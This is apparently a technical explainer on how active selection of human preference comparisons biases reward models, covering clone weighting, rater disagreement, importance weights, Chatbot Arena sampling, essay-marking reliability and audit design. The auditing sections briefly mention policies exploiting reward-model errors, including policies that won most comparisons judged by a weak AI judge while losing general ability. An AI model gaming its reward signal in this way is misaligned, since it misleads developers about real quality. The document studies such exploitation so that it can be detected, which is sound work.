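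Rules that favour large gaps can also lead the reward model to score outputs in the wrong order, as a variation on one of their proofs shows. Suppose c comes from a much stronger model than a and b. For 97% of raters, c has a reward of 5, a has 1 and b has 0. For the other 3%, b has a reward of 5 and the others have 0. If raters compared a with b directly, they would choose a 71% of the time. But c beats both by a wide margin, so a large-gap rule almost always pairs a or b with c. Against c, b wins 3.6% of the time and a wins 3.2%, so the reward model scores b above a. If the policy can rarely write anything as good as c, training pushes it towards b, even though 97% of raters prefer a.

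### Near-duplicate responses

The pool can distort the ranking if it contains many versions of the same answer. Suppose the policy writes six paraphrases of b, raters are indifferent between them, and every pair gets the same number of labels. The average win rate of a is then (6 × 55% + 60%) / 7 = 55.7%. Each version of b wins 45% of the time against a, 90% against c and 50% against the other five, which averages 55.0%. The extra copies of b therefore move a ahead of b, which led without them, although nobody's preferences have changed.

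Procaccia and colleagues call such near-duplicates approximate clones. They prove that adding one can substantially change the rewards that the standard fit gives to other responses. To correct for this, they weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then weight each comparison in proportion to the product of its two responses' weights.

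Adding a near-copy splits the original's weight and leaves the other weights almost unchanged. If a and c each have a third of the total weight and the six versions of b share the remaining third, the weighted average win rates are 55% for a and about 62% for b, so b is first again. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones if each rater values similar responses similarly.

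Another experiment compared the two fits on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who differed in how much they cared about food, art and romance. With the standard fit, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward in the original data, but adding near-duplicates put art first. With the weighted fit, the averages barely changed. This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but the data were built to expose it, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

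The weights also depend on how someone defines similarity, and that definition could count a correct drug dose and a dangerous one as similar. The theory assumes enough comparisons of every pair, so the weights can't replace labels on pairs that a selection rule skipped. A selection rule that avoids near-duplicates should reduce the problem they cause, though Procaccia and colleagues didn't test this.

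### How often raters disagree

This matters because raters often want different things. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as contested if raters disagreed about which response was better, leaving out pairs on which everyone reported a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one rater strongly preferred each response.

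Most of this disagreement doesn't look like carelessness. When Zhang and colleagues read samples of contested pairs, the most common cause was differing views on how long or detailed a response should be, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Other causes included formatting, prompts with more than one reasonable reading, and different ways of refusing a request. Mistakes in the responses, which raters may have missed or weighed differently, played a part in 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases.

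Ordinary reward models, which give each response a single score, don't detect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores indicated that raters disagreed about them. On a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1, the models got between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's answer instead of the majority answer didn't help.

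This complicates the expectation that uncertainty selection over-represents contested pairs. These models predicted a clear winner on many of them, so a rule that selects near-ties might well skip those pairs. AI judges have the same weakness. The one Zhang and colleagues tested named a winner in 74% of contested MultiPref pairs and 73% of pairs on which raters agreed.

Taking a majority vote before training hides all the disagreement. Halpern and colleagues point out that it also changes the voting rule. The fitted reward model then ranks responses by how many others each one beats by majority, which is called the Copeland rule. In the three-response example, this puts response a first, even when all pairs are equally represented.

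Models that predict a distribution of scores for each response do better. Zhang and colleagues trained one to predict a mean and a variance, without losing accuracy at predicting which response raters preferred. It scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

Siththaranjan and colleagues used a similar model to measure how much disagreement a whole dataset contains:

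r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within each response's scores)

A low r² means that much of the variation in preferences comes from something the model can't see, such as who the rater was. One test used Anthropic data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when the two were mixed without telling the model which was which, so the measure detected the conflict without labels.

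### Choosing raters as well as comparisons

Active learning can also choose the raters, usually by using the reliability numbers described earlier. Liu and colleagues describe refinements in which reliability varies with the type of prompt or the rater's background.

This works if raters share the same values and differ only in care or expertise. If they differ in values, the method can mistake disagreement for unreliability. Suppose the reward model in the three-response example has learned to rank a above b above c, because the rule skipped b–c. Raters whose own ranking is b, c, a make up 40% of the population and never contradict themselves. But they look like the least reliable raters because they agree with the model on only one of the three pairs, fewer than any other group.

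If the project then asks this group half as often, the average win rate becomes about 72% for a and 59% for b. The reward model would now rank a first even if raters compared all three pairs equally often. When the project selects only the pairs, the answers to each labelled pair still reflect the population's preferences. Selecting the raters too changes those answers, so even a perfectly flexible reward model will learn the preferences of the wrong population.

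A safer design would fix the mix of raters first, then select comparisons within each group. Developers could measure reliability with test questions that have agreed answers, such as which of two sums is correct, so that an unusual opinion doesn't count against a rater. They would still have to decide which population the mix should represent. Liu and colleagues list several possible targets, including average preferences, those of a subgroup, and a separate model for each person.

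### Mapping disagreement on purpose

Oversampling contested questions is desirable if the aim is to find out where people disagree and who is on each side, since pairs with an obvious answer waste labels. But a single-score reward model can't serve this aim, because it can't distinguish an even split among raters from agreement that the two outputs are equally good.

A model with a mean and variance for each response can show where people disagree, but not who holds which view. To show that, it has to give different groups different rewards, using either known facts about the raters or groups inferred from their answers. Inferring groups requires more than one answer per rater. For example, a population with the rankings a, b, c (45%), b, c, a (30%), b, a, c (15%) and c, a, b (10%) produces the same pairwise percentages as the original one (55%, 60% and 90%). If each rater judges only one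 pair, no number of labels can distinguish the two populations, although 10% of raters like c best in one and nobody does in the other. Asking each rater to compare c with both a and b would distinguish them.

Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out the mix of rater types. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), however, cites a result that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. The results depend on different assumptions, but both imply that a project should record which answers came from the same person and ask each person several related questions. A selection rule that scores each comparison separately does not ensure either.

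The training method must also be able to use contested pairs. Shirali and colleagues propose a DPO-style loss that recovers the policy with the best average reward when every type of rater has judged every pair. But it uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can do better. A project that had oversampled contested pairs would have to discard most of its data. They also propose training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores, which uses all the labels but takes more compute and storage.

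Another option is to avoid giving each response a single score. Nash learning from human feedback uses the win rate for each pair directly, and trains a policy to do as well as possible against whichever rival policy would beat it most often. In the three-response example, with no penalty for leaving the reference policy, the trained policy chooses a whether or not b–c is over-represented, because a beats both b and c. Gölz and colleagues prove that the method's worst-case guarantee doesn't depend on how often each pair comes up, as long as every pair comes up sometimes. If users pick their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, the policy achieves at least 43% of the best attainable average value. The proof assumes enough labels to know the win rate of every pair. With a language model, most of those win rates would have to come from a model trained on the selected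 comparisons, which could still be wrong about unlabelled pairs.

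## Correcting for selection with weights and randomness

If a selection rule picks some kind of comparison five times as often as random selection would, developers can count each of those labels a fifth as much. This factor, called an importance weight, scales each comparison's contribution to the reward model's training loss so that the weighted mix of comparisons matches the pool.

Suppose 90% of the comparisons in a pool are easy, with a loss of 0.2, and 10% are hard, with a loss of 1.0. The average loss over the pool is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.28. If half of the labels go to hard comparisons, the raw average is 0.60, more than twice the true value. The weight for each kind is its share of the pool divided by its share of the labels:

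- Easy comparisons: 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8
- Hard comparisons: 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2
- Weighted average loss: 0.5 × 1.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.28

Uneven weights usually reduce precision, because the result depends mostly on the heavily weighted labels. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is about 61% of the number of labels. For most purposes, 1,000 labels selected this way therefore give about as much precision as 610 random ones.

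That figure applies to quantities unrelated to difficulty, such as how often raters pick the response on the left. Selecting hard comparisons helps when estimating the average loss. In this example, the weighted estimate has a ninth of the variance of an estimate from the same number of random labels. Farquhar and colleagues prove that selecting each item with probability proportional to its loss is ideal, because it gives the exact pool average from any number of labels. Nobody knows the losses in advance, but a rule that roughly predicts them gets some of this benefit.

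### Why the rule has to be random

Weights correct for selection only if developers know each comparison's chance of being selected and that chance is above zero. Van Tulder and Loog describe a method for examples that arrive one at a time. The algorithm assigns each example a probability s, selects it at random with that probability, and gives it a weight of 1/s if selected. If a kind of example makes up a share P of the data, it gets labels in proportion to P × s, and multiplying by the weight of 1/s gives P again.

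The algorithm sets s high when the current classifier fits the labels so far only slightly better than the best alternative that would label the new example differently. It never sets s to zero, so it would eventually label the neglected group in Dasgupta and Hsu's example.

Most selection rules for comparisons simply take the highest-scoring pair. Its chance of selection is 1 and every other pair's is 0, and no weight can make up for a pair that had no chance. Farquhar and colleagues give two ways to make such a rule random:

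- Softmax selection picks pair i with probability proportional to exp(T · scoreᵢ). With T = 0, every pair is equally likely, and with a very large T the top pair almost always wins.
- A uniform share picks from the whole pool at random with probability ε, such as 0.1, and otherwise takes the top pair.

A pair with a mutual information of 0.53 bits is about 14 times as likely to be picked as a pair with 0 bits when T = 5, and about 40,000 times as likely when T = 20.

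A comparison's chance of being selected can be known and above zero but still too small to be useful. In Gleave and Irving's random draws of 16, a comparison in the middle of the pool's ranking could be selected, but so rarely that it would need a weight of about 2,000.

### Weights for a shrinking pool

A comparison leaves the pool once it has a label, which complicates the weights. The obvious weight is 1/(N · q), where N is the starting size of the pool and q is the probability that the rule picks this comparison next. Suppose a pool starts with four comparisons, each with a loss of 1, and the rule picks two at random, one after the other. The first pick has q = 1/4 and a weight of 1. The second has q = 1/3 and a weight of 0.75. The weighted average is 0.875, although the true average is 1. If all four were labelled, the weighted average would fall to 0.625.

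The estimate is too low because the second pick can represent only the three comparisons still in the pool. Farquhar and colleagues first fix this by adding the losses already observed, divided by N, to each later term. The result is unbiased, but it gives the two labels weights of 1.25 and 0.75, although both picks were random. Their levelled unbiased risk estimator removes this imbalance:

R = (1/M) · Σ vₘ · ℓₘ

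vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · ( 1 / ((N − m + 1) · qₘ) − 1 )

M is the number of labels, ℓₘ is the loss on the m-th labelled comparison, and qₘ is the probability with which the rule picked it. The weight vₘ has these parts:

- N − m + 1 is the number of comparisons in the pool just before the m-th pick. Multiplying it by qₘ gives how many times likelier the pick was than under random selection.
- One divided by that product is the ordinary importance weight for this step. Subtracting 1 leaves only its difference from the weight of a random pick.
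- (N − M)/(N − m) is the share of the comparisons left after this pick that will never get a label. It shrinks the correction as labelling covers more of the pool.
- The 1 at the front is the weight that every label would have under random selection.

For example, if people label 100 comparisons from a pool of 1,000, and the 50th was three times as likely to be picked as under random selection, its weight is 1 + (900/950) × (1/3 − 1) = 0.37. If it was a third as likely, its weight is 2.89. Every weight is 1 under random selection or once the whole pool has labels.

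Under this formula, the uniform share can put most of the weight on the random labels. With 1,000 labels from a pool of 10,000 and ε = 0.1, about 900 labels go to top-scoring pairs and 100 to random ones. The 100 random labels then carry about 95% of the total weight, so the labels chosen for their high scores have little effect on a weighted fit. Softmax selection avoids much of this problem because pairs with similar scores get similar probabilities.

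Farquhar and colleagues prove that the estimator is unbiased for a model whose parameters don't depend on the labels. Training a reward model on those labels makes its parameters depend on them, so the proof doesn't show that training with the weights produces a better reward model.

### What happened in training

In their first experiment, Farquhar and colleagues fitted a straight line to data that followed a curve. The pool had 101 points, including an outlying cluster of five, and the selection rule favoured points far from those already labelled. Unusual points had too much influence on the unweighted line, but adding weights brought it close to the line fitted to the whole pool and lowered its error on new data, even with few labels.

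They then trained a neural network with roughly 80,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits. They gave 10% of the training images random labels and made zeros 100 times as common as nines, to imitate problems found in real data. Each run started with ten random images and added more one at a time by softmax selection on BALD scores.

When the team estimated a fixed network's loss, the weights removed the bias and kept the variance similar or lower. But networks trained with the weights did slightly worse on test images than networks trained without them. The results were similar with balanced digits, pictures of clothing and other kinds of network, where the weights made little difference or did slight harm.

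Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposing biases. Selection favours hard images, which makes the average training loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low because a network fits its training images better than new ones. On the digits, the two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias with weights left the overfitting bias uncancelled. The straight-line model hardly overfitted, so the weights removed its only large bias.

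Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, tested this explanation on a network that overfits less. It averages predictions from several depths and favours the shallow, simpler ones when it has little data. If overfitting had hidden the benefit of the weights, the weights should have helped this network. On nine regression datasets, with 40 repeats, they again corrected the measured loss but did not change test performance.

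Murray and colleagues argue that the two biases can't cancel, because overfitting is a form of variance (the fitted model changes too much from one training set to another) and variance always adds to the error. They suggest that the weights remove a bias but that the extra variance from uneven weights cancels the gain. Their experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If either is, weights should work better with more labels, since overfitting and variance shrink as the training set grows, while the bias of a misspecified model doesn't.

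Large weights can also clearly harm a classifier. van Tulder and Loog built a dataset with two dense clusters and a thin ring of outliers around them, with each outlier labelled as if it belonged to the farther cluster. One type of classifier did consistently worse when trained on weighted, actively selected examples than on random ones, often because a single outlier had a very large weight. They had to tune the dataset carefully to produce this effect, so it is probably uncommon.

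### How far this bears on reward models

These experiments are only weak evidence about large reward models. The digit networks started from scratch and learned from a few dozen labels, whereas a reward model starts from a pretrained language model and may learn from tens of thousands of comparisons. Farquhar and colleagues argue that their simple task and network make the result stronger, because a correction that doesn't help a simple network is even less likely to help a complex one. But overfitting depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model.

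How much weighting the pairs affects the reward model probably depends more on how developers train the model than on its size. If they train only a final layer on frozen features, the model resembles the straight line, especially when there are many more labels than features. If they adjust billions of parameters, the model may fit almost every training pair. Weighting then has little effect, because the loss on each pair is close to zero whatever its weight.

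The experiments also measured average test performance, which can hide the rare errors that a policy exploits. Farquhar and colleagues expect their correction to matter less when the training data differ from the data the model will face, because that difference tends to be much larger than the selection bias. Optimising a policy creates such a difference. Weights therefore seem unlikely to make a large reward model much better or worse, and a developer who wants to use them should train the model with and without them and compare the results.

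### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has used importance weights with votes from real people, though to rank language models, not to train a reward model. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models chosen by the site, and votes for one. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a rule for choosing the two models in *Chatbot Arena* and analyse about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models.

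Their rule favours the pairs of models for which one more vote would most narrow the confidence interval of the win rate:

P(pair) ∝ √(V/n) − √(V/(n + 1))

V is the estimated variance for that pair, and n is its number of votes. If V is the same, a pair with 100 votes is about eight times as likely to be chosen as a pair with 400.

Each vote then gets a weight of 1/P(pair) in the Bradley–Terry fit, so that the ranking reflects an equal mix of all pairs of models. Without the weights, the ranking can depend on which pairs are most common. This simple weight is enough because the same two models can be compared again on a new prompt, so the pool doesn't shrink.

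Chiang and colleagues compared their rule with random choice in a simulation based on the real votes. The rule needed 4,400 votes to estimate the win rates to a precision of 0.2, 35% fewer than the 6,800 needed with random choice. It needed 16,400 votes to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores, which determine the ranking, to a precision of 0.3, only 5% fewer than the 17,200 needed with random choice. The simulated votes followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the test didn't show how well the weights protect the ranking when that model is wrong.

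The site, now called Arena, currently chooses models more evenly. According to Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, each public model is typically equally likely to appear, but new and leading models get extra comparisons. Arena reweights the votes so that these extra comparisons don't bias the scores, which partly addresses Gölz and colleagues' concern about oversampling such models.

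Weighting doesn't answer every complaint about selection. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reported that Arena showed proprietary models more often than open ones and removed fewer of them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* explained that the site shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, to improve the experience for users. Weights can correct the average effect of this uneven sampling, but the scores of models with fewer votes are still less precise. Weights also can't help if companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

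### Simpler remedies

Developers can also reduce selection bias by changing which comparisons they label, most easily by picking some at random. In the earlier example about length, raters chose the longer response 73% of the time, but uncertainty selection never picked the half of the pool in which responses differed by four paragraphs instead of one. The table shows what the reward model converges to when some labels go to random pairs, assuming uncertainty selection picks the rest at random from the one-paragraph pairs.

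| Random share of labels | Reward per paragraph, unweighted | Predicted win rate, four extra paragraphs | Effective sample size if weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 98% | – |
| 10% | 0.77 | 96% | 19% |
| 30% | 0.50 | 88% | 51% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 77% | 100% |

With weights, any random share above zero brings the reward per paragraph to 0.30, the same as with fully random selection. But with a 10% share, each four-paragraph pair needs a weight of 10, which makes 1,000 labels only as useful as about 190. Without weights, a 10% share barely helps, because one-paragraph pairs still dominate the data the model is fitted to. A more flexible reward model would gain more from the same random labels, since it could learn about long responses without changing its predictions for short ones.

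In *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning*, Jethava (2019) tested mixing random picks into uncertainty sampling on 22 classification datasets. Each run started from 100 examples with a deliberately distorted mix of classes and added 900 more. Uncertainty sampling beat random selection on 15 datasets but sometimes failed badly. On its worst dataset, it reached 55.4% accuracy, while random selection reached 69.5%. Picking 5% of the examples at random raised the 55.4% to 59.8%. Across all 22 datasets, the 5% share lowered accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points compared with pure uncertainty sampling.

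Jethava also tried selecting each example with probability proportional to its predictive entropy. This reached 69.4% on the worst dataset and was at most 0.4 points below random selection on any dataset, but it lost up to about one point where uncertainty sampling worked well. For a reward model, this rule would select a pair with a predicted probability of 98% about a seventh as often as a predicted tie, so raters would still see some of the model's confident errors.

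Diversity limits, such as a cap on comparisons per prompt, mainly reduce repetition. They also help with a problem that weights don't fix. Van Tulder and Loog point out that weights can make the average right while the labels still cover some kinds of example thinly, so the model learns little detail about them. A diversity limit can move labels to those examples, but it doesn't restore the pool's mix of examples.

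Stratifying prompts means dividing them into groups, such as coding, medicine and creative writing, and fixing each group's share of the labels in advance. The selection rule then operates only within groups, so it can't leave out a whole subject. Results can differ a lot between subjects. When Chiang and colleagues had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts per topic, GPT-4 won 97% of the time on Python game programming but only 53% on film recommendations.

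Fixed shares also keep the weights between groups moderate. If safety prompts make up 5% of the target distribution and get 20% of the labels, their weight is 0.25 and the weight of all other prompts is about 1.19. The effective sample size is then 88% of the number of labels. But selection can still bias the fit within each group, and the groups may be hard to define. Chiang and colleagues automatically sorted Arena's prompts into 600 topics, and the largest topic covered only 1% of the prompts.

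### What weights can't repair

If the rule never picks some of the comparisons in the pool, the levelled estimate leaves out their share of the loss. In the first example, a rule that never picked the hard 10% would give an average estimate of 0.18 instead of 0.28. Responses that nobody sampled are a worse problem because they aren't in the pool, so even the 0.28 doesn't include them.

Weights also can't correct for a change in how people answer. In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons partway through. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these votes favoured the response on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both effects by adding terms for them to its Bradley–Terry model.

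The pool may also fail to represent the uses developers care about. Arena's weights balance the pairs of models, but the prompts and votes still come from whoever visits the site. Chiang and colleagues expected these visitors to be mostly hobbyists and researchers, whose prompts may not resemble professional use. A reward model trained on such votes would have the same limitation, however carefully developers weighted the pairs.

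In principle, developers can weight the labels to represent a different target mix of comparisons by dividing each kind of comparison's share of the target by its share of the labels. But they would have to estimate both shares, and van Tulder and Loog warn that weights based on such estimates can be unreliable. Optimisation can also make the weights extreme. In an earlier example, it raised a bad kind of response from 0.1% of the policy's output to about 75%. Each bad response in a random sample of the old output would need a weight of 750 to represent the new output, and every other response would need a weight of about 0.25. A sample of 1,000 old responses would then be about as informative as two responses from the new policy. Developers would do far better to sample new responses from the changed policy and have people compare those.

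## Auditing a reward model trained on selected comparisons

Developers usually estimate a reward model's accuracy on comparisons kept out of training. If they take those comparisons from the selected set, the estimate depends on the selection rule as well as on the reward model.

Suppose a reward model agrees with raters on 95% of easy pairs and 60% of hard ones, and 90% of the pairs in the pool are easy. Its accuracy on the pool is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. Uncertainty selection favours hard pairs, so perhaps half of the selected set is hard. If developers hold out a random tenth of that set for testing, they will measure an accuracy of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Holding out a larger share would give about the same result, because the mix of easy and hard pairs would be the same.

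A rule that favours large gaps has the opposite effect and overstates accuracy. If it selects only easy pairs, the same reward model appears to be 95% accurate. Two teams that used different rules and tested on their own held-out comparisons could therefore measure accuracies 17.5 percentage points apart for identical models.

Uncertainty selection can hide errors too, because it tends to skip pairs on which the reward model is confident but usually wrong. Suppose these make up 2% of a pool and the model is right on only 20% of them. Held-out comparisons from the selected set would contain almost none. A random sample would include some, but they would lower average accuracy by only about 1.5 points, which is easy to overlook. It therefore helps to sort the pairs the model got wrong by predicted reward gap, largest first, because optimisation would reinforce the errors with the largest gaps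 most.

If developers know which held-out pairs are hard, they can recover the 91.5% by weighting the two kinds by their shares of the pool. As in training, weighting can't make up for kinds of pair that the rule never selected. It also doesn't make the training comparisons usable for an audit, because it doesn't remove the overfitting bias that Farquhar and colleagues describe.

### A warning from exam marking

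Some schools and exam boards mark essays by comparative judgement. Examiners compare two essays at a time and choose the better one, and a Bradley–Terry model turns their choices into a score for each essay. The adaptive version pairs essays with similar scores so far, much as uncertainty selection would. Its advocates reported very high reliability from fewer comparisons.

The usual measure of reliability estimates how much of the variation in scores reflects real differences between essays:

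reliability = 1 − (average squared error of the scores) / (variance of the scores)

Both quantities come from the same comparisons that produced the scores. Bramley and Wheadon (2015) showed by simulation in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* that adaptive pairing can substantially inflate the reliability estimate, which could exceed 0.8 even when the data were random.

Chance results can add up when most comparisons are between neighbours in the ranking. Suppose five equally good essays are ranked by luck, and each essay except the last happens to win three of its four comparisons with the one below it. The fitted gap at each step is log 3, or about 1.1, so the top essay scores 4.4 above the bottom one. The model predicts that the top essay would beat the bottom one in 99% of direct comparisons. A few direct comparisons would probably show that this is wrong, but adaptive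 pairing avoids them because the scores are so far apart.

Bramley and Vitello studied the problem with real examiners and 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One panel judged adaptively chosen pairs and another judged random pairs. The adaptive panel also judged nearly every possible pair among 20 of the essays. Hamilton and Tawn (2024) reanalysed the data in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*.

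| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 18 | 16 | 34 |
| Judgements per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores, as first reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| Standard deviation with a penalty on extreme scores | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

The adaptive scores were about three times as spread out as those from the combined data for the same essays. The wider spread alone can raise the reliability figure a lot. With a typical error of 0.8, reliability rises from 0.78 to 0.97 when the standard deviation goes from 1.7 to 4.65.

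The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, checked both sets of scores against the pupils' other marks in English language and literature, and the scores from random pairs predicted those marks better. The two panels had different judges, so pairing may not explain the whole difference, but a real rise in reliability from 0.72 to 0.97 should have improved the predictions.

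Hamilton and Tawn explain that a given set of choices produces the same fit however the pairs were selected. But adaptive pairing makes misleading sets more likely when each essay has few comparisons. The penalty in the table treats every essay as having won and lost a small fraction of an extra comparison against every other essay, which stops distant scores from drifting apart. A more common penalty, the default in some widely used software, reduced the adaptive standard deviation only to 3.76.

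The statistic can still be useful. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets and concluded that it can stand in for agreement between raters, but recommended a threshold of 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. The adaptive essay scores would have easily passed either threshold. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, in *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment*, note that the statistic may also be too high when raters apply different standards or the true differences are small.

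A reward model should be less prone to this problem because it doesn't fit a separate score for each response, so a lucky win has less effect. But developers should still be suspicious of any measure of reliability calculated from the selected comparisons alone, such as the spread of the scores or the agreement between ensemble members. As an independent check, they can collect new labels on comparisons that the selection rule didn't choose.

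### Which comparisons to audit

The right sample depends on what developers want to know.

| Random sample of | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The pool | Accuracy on the original mix of comparisons | Responses that the policy learns to write later |
| Pairs that the rule passed over | Errors that selection left uncorrected | The same |
| The current policy's responses | Whether the scores are good enough for the next round of training | What further optimisation will produce |
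| The optimised policy's responses | Whether the policy has learned to exploit the reward model | Good responses that the policy has stopped writing |

A sample of passed-over pairs corresponds to the discard sample in legal review. If people label 5,000 of 100,000 pairs, this sample is almost the same as a random sample of the pool, since 95% of the pool was passed over. The two differ more when people label much of the pool. Developers can learn more by separating the pairs skipped because the model's uncertainty was low from those skipped because they resembled pairs already chosen. Many errors in the low-uncertainty group would mean that the uncertainty estimates are misleading.

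It again helps to pair each of the optimised policy's responses with an older policy's response to the same prompt. If the reward model predicts that raters will prefer the optimised policy's response 80% of the time, but they do so only 55% of the time, much of the apparent improvement exists only in the reward model's scores.

The raters or judges in this test should also differ from those whose preferences trained the policy. In experiments by Oh and colleagues, some policies won more than 90% of comparisons judged by the weak AI whose labels they were trained on, while losing general ability. A second judge and a test of general ability would both help catch this.

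### How many labels an audit needs

If 1% of responses had a particular fault, the chance of finding none in 300 random responses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. If a random sample of 300 has no faulty responses, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. If it has one, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

This calculation suits clear faults, such as a high score for an answer with invented citations, but not ordinary disagreements with raters, because even a perfect reward model would disagree with about half the raters on an exact tie. For overall accuracy near 91.5%, a random sample of 300 pairs gives a margin of error of about 3.2 points either way. Reducing the margin to one point takes about 3,000 pairs, which would cost at least $3,000 at a dollar per label.

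A fault rate below 1% may still be too high. In an earlier example, optimisation raised a bad kind of response from 0.1% of the policy's output to between 5% and 75%, depending on how strongly the objective limited changes to the policy. Before optimisation, developers would need about 3,000 responses without the fault to rule out a rate of 0.1%. After optimisation, a random sample of 60 responses would have a 95% chance of containing at least one bad response, even at the 5% rate. Developers can therefore find such faults with few ratings by sampling the optimised policy before release, provided that raters can recognise them.

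Repeated use makes an audit set less reliable. This happens with the stopping bias that Lewis and colleagues described, and also when developers use the set to choose the best of several reward models. If ten versions were all 91.5% accurate and made independent errors, the highest score among them on 300 pairs would be about 94% on average. Versions of one model share many errors, so the actual overestimate should be smaller. Developers can avoid it by choosing a version on one audit set and reporting its accuracy on another.

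### Active testing

Random audits spend many labels on easy pairs. Active testing instead chooses which items people label so as to measure a finished model more precisely. A typical procedure has four steps:

1. A second model, called the surrogate, predicts the label of every item in the test pool.
2. The procedure gives each item a higher chance of selection if the surrogate expects the tested model to do badly on it.
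3. It draws items at random with those probabilities, and people label them.
4. It weights the results with the levelled estimator from the previous section, so that they represent the whole pool.

For a reward model, the surrogate could be an AI judge. The audit would then concentrate on pairs where the judge and the reward model disagree, but still include some where they agree.

The levelled weights are on firmer ground here than in training, because the tested model no longer changes in response to the labels.

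*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) applied active testing to versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 3 on text classification, such as deciding whether a film review was positive. The surrogate was a language model given a few labelled examples in its prompt and then left unchanged, because retraining it after every label would have taken a lot of compute. Across four datasets, active testing with this surrogate reduced the error of the estimated loss by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well even for testing a model with 70 billion.

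Active testing failed in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and target on the film reviews. Berrada and colleagues checked the 45 reviews whose labels were most surprising given the model's predictions and found that 75% of the labels were wrong. Active testing worked again once they removed the surprising items. An audit of human preferences can't safely do the same, because a surprising label may reflect a rater's slip, a minority opinion or a confident error by the reward model, which the audit is meant to find. Asking several more people to judge those pairs would be better than deleting them.

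Weighting worked less well on tasks where models write out their answers. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) tried two weighted versions on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, and neither beat random sampling. The paper attributes this to items that were easy for the surrogate but hard for the tested model. Such items are unlikely to be selected, so they get very large weights when they are. The paper's own method avoids individual weights. It has a smaller model answer each question ten times, sorts the questions into five groups by how much the answers differ in meaning, and samples at random within each group. On average, this method needed 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same precision.

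Grouping pairs, such as the easy and hard ones from the start of this section, improves precision most when each group's share of the labels is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its errors. This rule is called Neyman allocation.

| Share of audit labels given to hard pairs | Labels needed to match 1,000 random ones |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in the pool | 858 |
| 20%, the best share | 773 |
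| 50% | 1,051 |

Half-hard audit sets are therefore slightly worse than random ones for measuring average accuracy, even with the right weights. Nobody knows the best share for each group in advance, but matching the group's share of the pool is better than leaving it to chance. Liu, Liu and colleagues also chose a cautious formula, which never gives one group more than about 1.7 times as many labels per question as another, apart from rounding.

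An AI judge can also make an audit more precise without choosing any of the pairs. Suppose it labels the whole pool and disagrees with the reward model on 10% of pairs. In a random sample of 400 pairs, the judge disagrees with the reward model on 13%, and human raters do on 12%. The judge's rate is 3 points higher in the sample than in the pool, which suggests that the sample has a larger share of difficult pairs. Subtracting those 3 points from the human rate gives an estimated error rate of 9% for the pool. Any bias in the judge cancels on average, because it affects the 13% and the 10% alike.

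Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, combine this correction with active selection. They replace the loss ℓ on each labelled item with

ℓ − λ · ( ℓ̃ − R̃ )

where ℓ̃ is the loss according to the cheap labels, R̃ is its average over the whole pool, and λ sets the strength of the correction. The example above uses λ = 1. With the best λ, the variance of the estimate falls by a factor of 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the uncorrected estimate and the correction. A correlation of 0.7 therefore roughly halves the variance, while a correlation of 0.3 saves only 9%. They tested the method on images and tables of data, where it beat earlier methods, but not on human preferences.

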